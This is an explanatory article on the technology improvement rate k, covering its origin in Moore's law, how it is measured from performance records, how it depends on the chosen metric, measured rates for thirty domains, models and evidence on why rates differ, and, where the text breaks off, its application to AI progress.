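# The technology improvement rate as a measure of AI progress

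## What a technology improvement rate is

A technology improvement rate is a single number, k, for how fast a technology gets better. It rests on the empirical claim that the performance of most technologies grows exponentially over the long run, by a constant yearly factor that differs from one technology to another. Researchers have estimated such rates for batteries, computer chips, solar panels and a few dozen other technologies, often to judge which of two competing technologies will prevail. Some of them have since tried to estimate rates for artificial intelligence (AI) methods.

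### From Moore's observation to a general formula

The idea began with Gordon Moore, in 1965 the director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a maker of integrated circuits (chips that carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon). Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was writing about cost. If a manufacturer puts more components on a chip, each component gets cheaper, because the same silicon and the same package now serve more of them. Past some point too many chips come out defective, and the cost per component climbs again. So at any date there is a cheapest number of components per chip. Moore put it at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had been growing by roughly a factor of two a year. He saw no reason why this should not last another ten years, which would take the number to 65,000 by 1975. (The arithmetic is loose: ten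 doublings of 50 make about 51,000.)

This was a bold extrapolation. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, Moore had drawn his line through five points, covering 1959 to 1964. Still, in 1975 he reported that the industry had met the projection, and he slowed his forecast for the years ahead to a doubling every two years. The name "Moore's law" came from Carver Mead.

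Nothing in the pattern is peculiar to chips. Put any measure of performance in place of the component count, and any constant rate in place of the yearly doubling, and the result is

q(t) = q0 · exp(k(t − t0))

Here t is the date in years and q(t) is the technology's performance at that date. The reference date t0 is chosen for convenience, and q0 is performance at t0. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The constant k is the technology improvement rate, measured per year. Benson and Magee (2015) use the formula in this form in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) use the name "Generalized Moore's Law" for the claim that all technologies obey the formula, each with its own k.

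Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the formula into

ln q(t) = ln q0 + k(t − t0)

which is the equation of a straight line. This is why charts of Moore's law have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications. On such a chart exponential growth is a straight line and k is its slope; Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, define the rate in exactly this way. (If the logarithms are to base 10, as they often are on printed charts, multiply the slope by 2.303 to get k.) A trend that bends on a logarithmic chart has no single k, only a different slope for each stretch.

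### Rate and level are separate facts

In the formula, q0 is the height of the line and k is its slope. Neither determines the other, so a technology can perform badly and improve fast, or perform very well and hardly improve at all. Performance has units, such as watts per kilogram, and it makes no sense to ask whether a battery's watts per kilogram are better than a chip's transistor count. Those units cancel in k, which is a plain number per year, so a battery's rate can be compared with a chip's.

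If two technologies serve the same purpose and both rates hold, the formula also gives the date at which the faster improver catches up. The newcomer has to close the gap between the two logarithms, and it closes it at a speed equal to the difference between the two rates:

years to crossover = ln(q_old / q_new) / (k_new − k_old)

A technology that performs far worse than the incumbent can catch up fairly soon if it improves much faster. If a newcomer performs a tenth as well as the incumbent and improves at k = 0.35, against the incumbent's 0.05, it catches up in ln(10) / 0.30 years, or a little under eight. If it started at a hundredth of the incumbent's performance, it would take twice as long, about fifteen years.

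That is most of the practical appeal of k. Guo, Park and Magee (2016), in *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure*, claim that a technology that improves much faster than its rivals will almost always end up dominating its market. If both rates stay constant, it follows from algebra that the faster improver will eventually perform better, but the claim about markets needs evidence, and the evidence is modest. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, studied how internet delivery displaced discs sent by post for music and video. They asked whether people began to switch in earnest at about the time the performance curves crossed. They concluded that the two cases support the idea, though they caution that it reduces technical uncertainty without removing it. Two well-known successes, examined after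 the fact, can't establish much more than that.

### Doubling times, yearly multipliers and a trap with percentages

Few people have an intuition for k itself, so it helps to convert it. Performance has doubled when exp(k × time) equals 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.693 / k

and over one year performance multiplies by exp(k). Three values cover a wide range:

| k (per year) | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
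|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 2 years | 1.4 times | about 6 times |
| 0.92 | about 9 months | 2.5 times | about 100 times |
| 1.96 | about 4 months | 7.1 times | about 18,000 times |

Conversely, k is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in years. Moore's original forecast of yearly doubling therefore gives k = 0.69, and his revised 1975 forecast gives k = 0.35, the first row of the table. Over a decade, growth is about 1,000 times at the original rate and 32 times at the revised one.

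Papers in this literature usually give k as a percentage, so k = 0.35 appears as "35% per year". This means that performance multiplies by exp(0.35), or 1.42, each year, not by 1.35 as it would if the percentage worked like an interest rate or an economic growth rate. The difference is negligible for slow technologies but grows with k. At 3% the correct multiplier is 1.0305 rather than 1.030, and at 65% it is 1.92 rather than 1.65. The fastest entry in the survey by Singh and colleagues, a group of patents on managing computer networks, has a rate of "228.8% per year", or k = 2.288. This is a yearly multiplier of nearly 10, rather than 3.3, and gives growth of about 93,000 times over five years, rather than about 380 times.

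The quoted percentage is k, not the yearly gain, as the definitions show. Basnet and Magee define the rate as the slope of ln q against time and then quote rates of 3 to 65% a year. Singh and colleagues get their percentages from an equation whose output is the k in the exponent. The wording can be confusing, though. Benson and Magee's 2015 article describes exponential growth as a constant percentage change per year. That is true of any exponential, but that percentage is exp(k) − 1, which for the network patents would be 886%.

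### What the rate belongs to: domains and metrics

An improvement rate has to describe something specific, and "technology" is too loose a word because people use it for a single invention, for an industry and for everything engineers do. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) chose the technological domain. Singh and colleagues quote their definition of a domain as the set of artifacts that fulfil one generic function using one recognisable body of knowledge.

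A domain is defined by both its function and the body of knowledge it uses. Sending an album over the internet and posting it on a disc have the same function, distributing recorded sound, but one relies on transmitting signals through wires and the other on moving objects. They are therefore separate domains, so it is meaningful to ask when one will overtake the other. Internet audio and internet video share a body of knowledge but differ in function, so Benson and Magee count them as two domains as well. How finely to divide technologies into domains is partly a matter of choice. Guo and colleagues treat batteries as a domain, with energy storage as the function, and the various types of battery as sub-domains, each of which may have its own improvement rate.

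The rate describes a whole domain over decades. It is based on the best performance anyone had achieved by each date. A single product or component may well follow an S-curve instead, improving quickly and then levelling off, while the domain keeps improving through newer designs.

A rate also needs a performance metric, the measured quantity q. Benson and Magee ask that it capture the function of the domain and include what buyers care about when they choose; for solar panels they use watts per dollar. Good metrics are normally ratios, such as output per dollar or per kilogram, because otherwise a manufacturer could raise the metric just by building a bigger device. Some metrics are products of other quantities. For internet audio, the number of albums a dollar can deliver depends on the price of bandwidth and on how far software can compress the recording. The logarithm of a product is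 a sum, so the rates add. If compression improves at 0.1 a year and bandwidth per dollar at 0.3, albums per dollar improve at 0.4.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) argue in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* that no single metric can represent a whole technology. A computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price, and one car may be faster while another is cheaper. They used the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit because it is available for many technologies, but conceded that even the unit changes over time. A transistor on a modern chip, for example, is different from the separate transistor of earlier decades. Singh and colleagues read the work by Magee and colleagues as showing that different metrics within a domain give about the same k. If so, the choice of metric matters a great deal for the level but not very much for the rate, which makes it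 easier to speak of a single rate for a domain. However, this result comes from physical technologies with long records.

### How the idea spread beyond chips

An older alternative to Moore's law comes from Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that the cost of airplanes falls as a power of cumulative production. Each doubling of the number ever built cuts the unit cost by the same proportion, however long the doubling takes. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become indistinguishable when cumulative production grows exponentially, because each doubling then takes the same amount of time.

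Others collected evidence that exponential improvement was common. Singh and colleagues list William Nordhaus's 1996 and 2007 studies among the main contributions. They credit two papers by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, from 2006 and 2008, with showing that technologies improve exponentially but at widely different rates. Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has co-authored most of the later work on k.

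By the 2010s the datasets were large enough to test the general claim. Nagy and colleagues assembled cost and production figures for 62 technologies, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They found roughly exponential improvement well outside information technology, in areas such as beer production and offshore gas pipelines, though it was slower there. The fits ranged from very good to rather poor, which they attributed partly to short and noisy series. Cumulative production also grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's argument requires, so Moore's law forecast costs nearly as well as Wright's law. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in the working-paper version of *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, found better fits, with the logarithm of performance correlating strongly with time in all 28 domains they studied.

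The generalised Moore's law has decent support in the domains where people have been able to check it, but those domains are a selective sample. A domain can enter these datasets only if somebody measured its performance consistently for many years, and Singh and colleagues note that this has rarely, if ever, happened in software or clinical medicine. By their count, a little over 30 domains have reliable measured rates, and together they account for less than 15% of US patents.

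### Why anyone wants the rate for AI

AI is mostly software, and it has several competing methods whose current prominence may be a poor guide to their future. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple computing units on large amounts of data, has been the most prominent for years, while systems that reason with explicit rules have been out of fashion. People planning research would want to know if an unfashionable method were improving faster. *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) gives this reason for estimating k for the subfields of AI.

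They also name the obstacle, the lack of a precise method for measuring and comparing the performance of different AI methods. An AI method has an accuracy, a speed, an energy use and a degree of transparency, and there is no agreed way to combine these into one q. The definition of a domain also fits AI awkwardly, because deep learning is one body of knowledge that serves many functions. Nor is a rate enough to predict when one method will overtake another. The crossover formula needs the present gap in performance as well as the two rates, so someone who has k for two AI methods but no common q can tell which is improving faster, but not when it will catch up, or whether it will do so within a useful span of time.

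Researchers can obtain k in two ways. They can fit the straight line to performance figures from many dates, which gives a measured rate, or infer k from the domain's patents and the citations between them, which gives a patent-based rate. MIT News reported that Magee turned to the US patent record in 2010, hoping it held enough information to be linked to the pace of technical change. The patent-based method can estimate k for a technology without any performance data for it, though researchers used such data from thirty or so other technologies to calibrate the method.

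## Measuring the rate from performance records

Most of the work in measuring the rate is choosing which past performance figures to use, and this choice also leaves the most room for disagreement. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those figures then takes a minute in a spreadsheet.

### From old records to a slope

To measure the rate for batteries, someone first has to define the domain as devices that store energy electrochemically, which excludes flywheels and capacitors. Then they need a metric. *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) uses metrics that divide an output by an input. For batteries, the output is stored energy and the input can be weight, volume or money, so the candidate metrics are watt-hours per kilogram, per litre and per dollar.

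The data should cover decades. If the last figure in a series is wrong by a factor of two, the slope of a line drawn from the first point to the last is off by ln 2 divided by the length of the series. The error is 0.07 over ten years and 0.02 over thirty-five. Slow domains need the longest records. Moore saw a tenfold improvement in about three and a half years, and Magee estimates that someone working on batteries or turbines would have had to work for about forty years to see as much.

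In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) assembled records of energy technology from many sources, going back to the 1880s. They generally trusted government reports, gave most weight to figures that appeared in several sources, and preferred journals that reported regularly to one-off articles. They also converted all prices to 2005 dollars, because inflation would otherwise look like technical decline in any metric with dollars in the denominator.

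The analyst then keeps only the figures that beat all earlier ones. A cheap battery from 2000 that stores less than an expensive one from 1995 is left out because it did not improve the best available performance. However, an exaggerated figure easily passes this filter, and the analyst then discards accurate later figures that fall short of it.

What remains is to take the natural logarithm of each surviving figure and fit a line by least squares, which means choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Writing t̄ for the average date and ȳ for the average of the logarithms, the slope is

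k = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(ln qᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Points far from the average date count most in the fit, so the oldest and newest records largely determine the estimated rate. The fit also produces R², the share of the variation in ln q that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0 to 1, and at 1 every point lies on the line.

### A worked example

Intel's 4004 microprocessor of 1971 had roughly 2,300 transistors, and its Core 2 Duo of 2006 had roughly 291 million. With only two points there is nothing to fit, and the slope is the difference in logarithms divided by the difference in years:

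k = (ln 291,000,000 − ln 2,300) / (2006 − 1971) = (19.49 − 7.74) / 35 ≈ 0.336

This means doubling about every 2.1 years, close to the two years that Moore forecast in 1975.

The published rate for transistors per chip, based on 12 points between 1972 and 2006, is 0.363, which means doubling every 1.9 years. Some disagreement between the two estimates is expected because they use different points and start dates. The difference is small but compounds over time. Over 35 years, k = 0.363 implies growth of about 330,000 times, whereas the count actually grew about 127,000 times between those two Intel chips. This difference matters for forecasting a transistor count, though not for comparing chips with batteries.

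### Thirty measured rates

The 0.363 comes from *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which gives the data and rates for each domain. Triulzi and Magee took 28 of the domains from Benson and Magee's earlier work and added permanent magnets and hybrid corn. They count 398 observations, although the numbers they list for the separate domains add up to 389, or about 13 per domain. They kept only records, and where a series was long enough, they used only points from after 1976 to match the period covered by the patent data they used for a second set of estimates.

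| Domain | Metric | Points | Period | k | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | bushels per acre | 20 | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Combustion engines | watts per kg | 24 | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 0.82 |
| Batteries | watt-hours per kg | 13 | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 0.95 |
| Solar panels | watts per dollar | 35 | 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| Fuel cells | kilowatts per dollar | 5 | 1970–1996 | 0.144 | 0.99 |
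| Integrated circuits | transistors per chip | 12 | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 0.97 |
| 3D printing | composite of five properties | 5 | 1991–2006 | 0.376 | 0.92 |
| Optical telecommunication | bandwidth × distance per dollar | 13 | 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 0.93 |

Of the thirty domains, hybrid corn improves most slowly, at a rate that would double yields in 58 years, and optical telecommunication improves fastest, at a rate that would double performance in 13 months. Half the domains have a k below 0.15. Integrated circuits, the standard example of fast progress, rank seventh, behind optical and wireless transmission, magnetic resonance imaging, memory chips, 3D printing and CT scanners. R² ranges from 0.73 for superconductors to 0.99 for fuel cells and camera sensors.

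### How much a good fit proves

One of the two best fits in the collection is for fuel cells, which have five data points. 3D printing also has five, milling machines and magnetic resonance imaging have six, and a third of the domains have fewer than ten.

R² is a weak test of exponential improvement in such short series. Records can only rise, and a few rising points will lie fairly close to some upward line whatever the real shape of the trend. For example, a technology whose performance on five evenly spaced dates is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is not improving exponentially, since its growth falls from 100% in the first interval to 25% in the last. An exponential fit still gives an R² of 0.95, which is higher than the R² for 3D printing.

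The margin of error on the slope is more informative. For a series of n points, standard regression theory gives

standard error of k = k × √((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2))

For 3D printing, the published figures and this formula give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.58, so the doubling time could be anything from fourteen months to four years. The interval for fuel cells is narrower, at 0.12 to 0.17. For integrated circuits it is 0.32 to 0.41, which includes the 0.336 from the two Intel chips. All these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that every listed point went into the fit and that the points scatter independently around the line, whereas each record builds on the one before.

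In their 2014 working paper, Magee and colleagues recommended that analysts screen trends by confidence intervals as well as R², and reported that all 28 of their domains passed. But a rate can be clearly above zero and still be very uncertain. The five data points for 3D printing are good evidence that the machines were improving, but not that they were improving faster than chips.

A fitted line can also hide the fact that progress has nearly stopped. Koh and Magee measured the power that a dollar buys in engines, turbines and motors and found that it had improved by 6.4% a year since 1896. But they also observed very little progress in the last 60 years of the record. The fit's R² was 0.74, which is above the 0.7 that Magee and colleagues later used as the threshold for a good fit.

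Such pauses may be common. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 18 plateaus in eleven performance series, by visual inspection and without statistical tests, and reports that plateaus often last for decades. An ongoing plateau is especially hard to see in a series made only of records, because years without a record add no points and the data end just as they would if people had stopped taking measurements.

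A handful of points also can't settle which kind of curve to fit. Magee fitted a logistic curve, a common form of S-curve, to Moore's original data. Its ceiling was below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had reached about a billion. The exponential turned out to be the better choice, but Moore's few points could not have shown that.

The measured rate also depends on which records are used. For batteries, always measured in watt-hours per kilogram, Koh and Magee found 2.8% a year over 1884–2005. Benson's 2014 doctoral thesis, *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics*, gave about 3.4%. Triulzi and Magee's table has 7.0% for a series that starts in 1970. The doubling time is 25 years at the first rate and 10 at the last. Lithium-ion batteries, invented in the 1980s, probably explain part of the difference, because they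 affect a series that starts in 1970 far more than one that starts in 1884. If so, the trend for batteries bends upward and has no single k, even though the long series fits a straight line with an R² of 0.94.

The estimated rate for hybrid corn also depends on the data source, though on a smaller scale. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, took yields from patent documents and from field tests in several US states, and got rates between 0.012 and 0.024. The collection of thirty uses the lowest of these.

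### How k depends on the metric

Even with perfect data, k would depend on how the analyst expresses performance. If q grows at rate k, then qᵃ grows at rate a × k, because ln(qᵃ) = a ln q and the slope of the logarithm is therefore a times as large.

CT scanners show how easily the choice of metric can change k. Their metric in the collection is resolution along a line divided by scan time, which gives k = 0.367. A radiologist might just as reasonably count the small cubes the scanner can distinguish in a cubic centimetre of tissue, a number that grows with the cube of the linear resolution. If all the progress had been in resolution, switching to this count would raise k from 0.367 to 1.10 for the same machines. R² can't show which metric is right, because stretching the vertical axis moves the points and the line together and leaves R² unchanged.

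Raising the metric to a power a doesn't change the crossover date for two technologies measured on it, because a multiplies both the gap in log performance and the difference in rates, and so cancels. It can change comparisons across domains. For example, whether CT scanners improve faster than chips depends on whether one measures scanner resolution in lines or cubes.

Composite metrics also inflate k, because the rates of their parts add up. The metric for 3D printing is printing speed times build volume, divided by the product of layer thickness, machine size and cost. If each of these five properties improved at a rate of 0.075, the total would be the published 0.376. 3D printing could therefore match the rate of integrated circuits even if none of its properties improved much faster than the energy a battery stores per kilogram. Several other metrics in the collection don't follow the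 advice to use ratios. Transistors per chip goes up when a manufacturer makes a larger chip, and the aircraft metric, passengers times miles per hour, goes up with a larger plane.

Some measures of performance, such as engine efficiency, can't grow exponentially for long because they have a ceiling. Koh and Magee report that the efficiency of steam power rose from under 1% in 1700 to about 40% in 2000, and they estimate that engines in general improved by 1.3% a year (R² = 0.95). At that rate, efficiency would rise from 40% in 2000 to over 100% around 2070, which is physically impossible.

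Accuracy on a test has the same defect. Suppose a system scores 90%, then 95% a year later, then 97.5% the year after. Measured by accuracy, k is 0.054 in the first year and 0.026 in the second, and it must keep shrinking because a score of 90% can never grow by more than a factor of 1.11. The error rates for the same results are 10%, 5% and 2.5%, so 1/error doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40, with a constant k of 0.69. Both descriptions are correct, but only 1/error can grow at a constant rate over a long period. However, if 1% of the answers in the test's key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly still shows an error of about 1%, so 1/error levels off near 100.

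An index whose zero is arbitrary has no well-defined improvement rate. The collection includes the critical temperature of superconductors, below which they lose all electrical resistance, and a rate for it makes sense only because the Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. In degrees Celsius, many of the values would be negative and have no logarithm. Indices of AI capability have the same problem, including the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on a single scale. If an index goes from 100 to 110 in a year, k is 0.095. Subtracting 90 from every value changes nothing about the systems, but the index then goes from 10 to 20 and k is 0.69. The index rises by ten points a year in both cases, but that is a linear rate, whereas k is an exponential one. Treating the index as a logarithm and taking q = exp(index) solves the problem of the zero, because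 shifting the index then only multiplies q by a constant, which leaves k unchanged. However, the size of a point is still a convention, and k scales with it.

### Whether different metrics agree in practice

Magee's answer to worries of this kind is the claim that metrics within a domain give about the same k. Barry and colleagues report that the work on 28 domains drew on 71 metrics, or two to three per domain. The figures in Koh and Magee allow a direct check, because they measured the same energy technologies in several ways:

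| Annual progress | Per kilogram | Per litre | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors (power) | 2.6% | 2.6% | not given separately |
| Batteries (stored energy) | 2.8% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Capacitors (stored energy) | 14.8% | 21.5% | 18.3% |

The rates per litre and per kilogram agree exactly for motors and fairly well for batteries. For capacitors, the rate per litre is almost one and a half times the rate per kilogram, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. In information technology, bandwidth improved at 18.9% a year, and bandwidth per unit of cable length and cost at 19.1%. Calculations per second grew at 36.8% a year, and calculations per second per dollar at 30.9%.

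Electricity transmission is an exception. Measured as power times distance, it improved at 13.2% a year, but only at 4.3% when measured per dollar of construction cost. Koh and Magee admit that their cost estimates are unreliable, but they think the gap is real because higher voltages and longer lines raised costs almost as fast as they raised capability. Triulzi and Magee's table uses the measure without cost and gives transmission a k of 0.149. If it used the measure that includes cost, transmission would probably rank among the slowest domains in the collection.

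Magee's claim has to be limited to the simple ratios that engineers normally use, because squaring any metric q doubles its k. For those ratios it holds roughly, usually to within a factor of 1.5. The fastest of the thirty domains improves more than fifty times as fast as the slowest, so an error of that size will hardly ever make a slow domain look fast. But it is far too large for us to tell whether CT scanners (0.367), integrated circuits (0.363) or LEDs (0.362) are improving fastest.

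## Why rates differ, and whether spending changes them

The choice of metric cannot explain why optical telecommunication improves so much faster than hybrid corn. Magee and his co-authors argue that the rate depends on the engineering of the domain, and that the effort people put into it matters little. They therefore don't think rates differ because some industries spend much more on research than others.

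### A shared pool of ideas

Basnet and Magee separate ideas from the devices that use them. Light that strikes the inside surface of a dense material at a shallow enough angle reflects back into it. Using this natural effect to send light down a glass fibre is, in their terms, an operating idea. Engineers use the same effect in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting, so the model puts the operating ideas of every field into one pool that all domains can draw on.

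New ideas come from combining old ones. In each time step every idea takes part in one attempted combination on average, so a pool of N ideas produces N/2 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + P/2 per step, and its exponential growth rate is

K = ln(1 + P/2)

With P = 0.25, K is 0.118. The growth is exponential because each new idea joins the pool and can produce further ones, as with compound interest.

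Taken literally, this would let inventors recombine the same two ideas forever. Basnet and Magee therefore added a rule that no idea may use the same basic idea twice, which caps the total at 31 ideas if there are five basic ones and at about a million if there are twenty. Growth then flattens into an S-curve unless science supplies new basic ideas. In simulations that started with five basic ideas and rarely gained more, K fell to 0.039 and progress came in bursts between long stagnations. K stayed near 0.118 in simulations that started with twenty.

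Nothing so far distinguishes batteries from chips. The differences come from two numbers that belong to each domain. One is d, the number of components affected by a change to a typical component, counting the component itself. An idea that improves one part of a machine is useless if it harms the neighbouring parts more, so a domain with many interactions absorbs fewer ideas. The other number, A, describes how strongly performance responds to the design variable that engineers adjust, such as size: performance varies as that variable to the power A. Together they give

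absorbed ideas ∝ (ideas in the pool)^(1/d)

performance ∝ (absorbed ideas)^A

k = A × K / d

The middle line assumes that the design variable changes in proportion to the number of absorbed ideas. This is a simplification, and Basnet and Magee offer no separate evidence for it.

### Design complexity

The factor 1/d comes from a model in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) that treats innovation as trial and error. A design consists of components, each with its own cost. At each attempt, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and the components it affects. It keeps the change only if the total cost of those components falls.

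The simplest case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its present cost is c, a random alternative has probability c of being cheaper, and a successful one halves the cost on average. Every success therefore cuts the cost by about the same proportion, but successes become rarer. At a cost of 0.1 one attempt in ten works, and at 0.01 only one in a hundred. The cost ends up falling in proportion to one over the number of attempts. If several components have to improve together, success is rarer still, and in general

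cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of one component. When γd is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. When it is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about a fifth. The total number of components doesn't appear in the exponent, so a large machine with few interactions can improve faster than a small tangled one.

In real designs, some components have more connections than others, so the component that improves most slowly limits how fast the whole design improves. A single bottleneck like this also makes progress erratic, because the cost hardly changes for long periods and then drops sharply when someone improves that component.

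In this model, costs fall with the cumulative number of attempts rather than with time. If engineers make the same number of attempts every year, costs fall more and more slowly, so there is no constant k. A constant k requires the cumulative number of attempts to grow exponentially. If that number grows at rate g, then k = g/(γd), so k depends on the growth of effort as well as on the design.

### Engines against chips

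Basnet and Magee use combustion engines and integrated circuits to illustrate the role of scaling. The power an engine generates grows with its volume, while the heat it loses grows with its surface area. A larger engine therefore gives more power per unit of volume, but the gain is at most roughly proportional to its length, so A is about 1 or less. Chips improve as they get smaller, because halving the width of a transistor roughly doubles its speed and lets four times as many fit in the same area. The same area can then do about eight times as much computation, which gives an A of 3, or closer to 4 if the layers also get thinner.

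With equal d, chips should improve at least three times as fast as engines. The measured rates in Triulzi and Magee's collection are 0.363 for chips and 0.057 for engines, a ratio of 6.4. The model can account for the rest of the difference if a part of an engine affects about twice as many other parts as a part of a chip does. There is some reason to expect this, since the engineer Daniel Whitney argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent modules than devices that carry information, because power passes efficiently only between parts that match and because side effects such as waste heat spread. But Basnet and Magee did not measure d for either domain in this comparison, so the factor of two is only the value that would make the model fit the measured rates.

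The numbers are also less consistent than they look. An exponent A of 3 applies to computation per unit of volume, but the 0.363 is for transistors per chip, where shrinking the transistor gives an A of only 2. On that metric, engines would need about three times as many interactions as chips. The engine formula also has no constant A. Its A equals the heat lost divided by the net power, which is 1 for an engine that loses half of what it generates but only 1/9 for one that loses a tenth. An engine that keeps growing should therefore improve more and more slowly. Basnet and Magee accept that the power law is often an approximation and that two domains are not a rigorous test, and they ask for reliable scaling factors from at least ten.

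### Does effort matter?

Basnet and Magee conclude from the model and earlier data that the level of effort in a domain is not important to its rate of progress. Singh and colleagues suggest more broadly that Moore's law is independent of effort over the long term. The data are about patents. Benson and Magee found no correlation across 28 domains between k and either the number of patents or the pace of patenting, and Magee and colleagues found exponential improvement even where patenting did not grow exponentially. On this view, a growing body of knowledge is equally available to every domain, and a domain's own engineering determines how much it benefits.

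This is decent evidence that a larger number of patents doesn't by itself explain why chips improve so fast. It is much weaker evidence about whether engines would improve faster if their makers tripled the research budget, because a comparison between domains doesn't show how a change in spending affects a single domain.

The model can't settle the question either, because it has no variable for the number of people working in a domain. Every new idea in the model is instantly available everywhere, so local effort has no effect by assumption. But total effort across the economy has to grow, because every idea takes part in an attempt at every step, so the number of attempts must rise with the number of ideas. Basnet and Magee call this growth in attempts a critical assumption, and support it by pointing to the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates.

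The work on design complexity does support the narrower claim that a one-off increase in spending may well not turn a slow domain into a fast one, although spending still makes a difference. Suppose a domain permanently doubles its attempts per year, and attempts then grow at the same percentage rate as before. With γd = 3, performance eventually ends up about 26% higher than it would have been, but k returns to its old value. Raising k permanently requires effort to keep growing at a faster rate than before.

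### Wright's law and the problem of telling causes apart

Production records look like a good place to test this. Under Wright's law, a typical product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.32. If production is the cause, a government can speed up progress by buying more. Moore's law, as Nagy and colleagues interpret it, makes progress depend on time and not on anything people control, such as research and development. The two sound incompatible, but Sahal's argument takes only three lines:

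cost = B · x^(−w)

x = x0 · exp(r · t)

cost = B · x0^(−w) · exp(−w · r · t)

The first line is Wright's law, with x for cumulative production, w for the exponent and B for a constant. The second is the assumption that x grows exponentially at rate r from a starting value x0. Substituting it into the first gives Moore's law, with k = w × r. If w is 0.32 and cumulative production grows at 0.3 a year, k is about 0.10. The price record then looks the same whether experience or the passage of time brought the price down. Nagy and colleagues estimated w, r and k separately for their 62 technologies and found that k/r agreed closely with w.

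More data of the same kind doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's in forecasting only if the growth of cumulative production fluctuates a great deal. It seldom does, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. Causation may also run the other way, with lower prices leading people to buy more. The paper also cites work by Jeffrey Funk and Magee on technologies that improved considerably while production experience hardly accumulated. That work is evidence against production being the only cause of progress, but not against effort as a cause, because research can go on without production.

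### Evidence from wartime factories

The Second World War broke the usual link between time and production. Military need, much more than price, determined what American factories made, and orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) used this to separate the two explanations. Ford, for example, began building an armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the next spring, yet the labour needed per vehicle kept falling more or less continuously.

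They estimated how much of the decline in cost was associated with experience, meaning cumulative production, and how much with a steady time trend. The time trend accounted for 33% of the decline in 152 monthly series on the labour needed for ships, aircraft and vehicles, 60% in data on the unit costs of more than 500 military products, and 54% in ten indices of contract prices. They conclude that experience and time contributed roughly equally.

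The evidence is not equally firm in all three datasets. When Lafond and colleagues let each category of contract prices have its own time trend, the effect of experience on those prices disappeared, although the margin of error was large. The labour result held up. "Experience" also covers anything else that grew along with production, possibly including research, for which they had no monthly figures by product. The factories were mostly mass-producing fixed designs, whereas the rates in Triulzi and Magee's collection come from successive new designs. The study is therefore good evidence that large orders can make a given product cheaper, at least for some products, but only indirect evidence that spending speeds up the improvement of designs.

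### Eighteen times the researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity in semiconductors has been falling by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the exponential growth described by Moore's law continued because increases in research made up for its declining productivity.

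This too is a correlation. Chipmakers may have hired more researchers because sales were booming. But if effort made no difference, the industry could have made the same progress with an eighteenth of the researchers, which is hard to believe.

A rough calculation shows how much the improvement rate, k, could depend on growth in research. Suppose performance is a power of all the research done so far, as cost is a power of attempts in the model of design complexity. If research grows at 0.068 a year and transistor counts at 0.35, the power is about 5. If the number of researchers then stops growing, accumulated research rises linearly instead of exponentially, and k halves within about fifteen years. On a chart, this would look like a technology approaching a physical limit, even though the only cause was that the number of researchers had stopped growing.

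### AI, where the inputs have not been steady

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, relate five decades of AI output to computing and labour with a standard formula from economics:

output = productivity × compute^0.2 × researchers^0.8

Compute here is the total stock of computing power in the US, and researchers are people employed as computer scientists or systems analysts. The exponents come from the share of value added that goes to pay in research and development organisations, not from AI data. That share is about 80%, and under textbook assumptions about competitive markets it equals the exponent on labour. Only the productivity constant, which sets the height of the curve, is fitted to each measure of output.

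As with composite metrics, the rates add, each multiplied by its exponent:

k(output) = 0.2 × k(compute) + 0.8 × k(researchers) + k(productivity)

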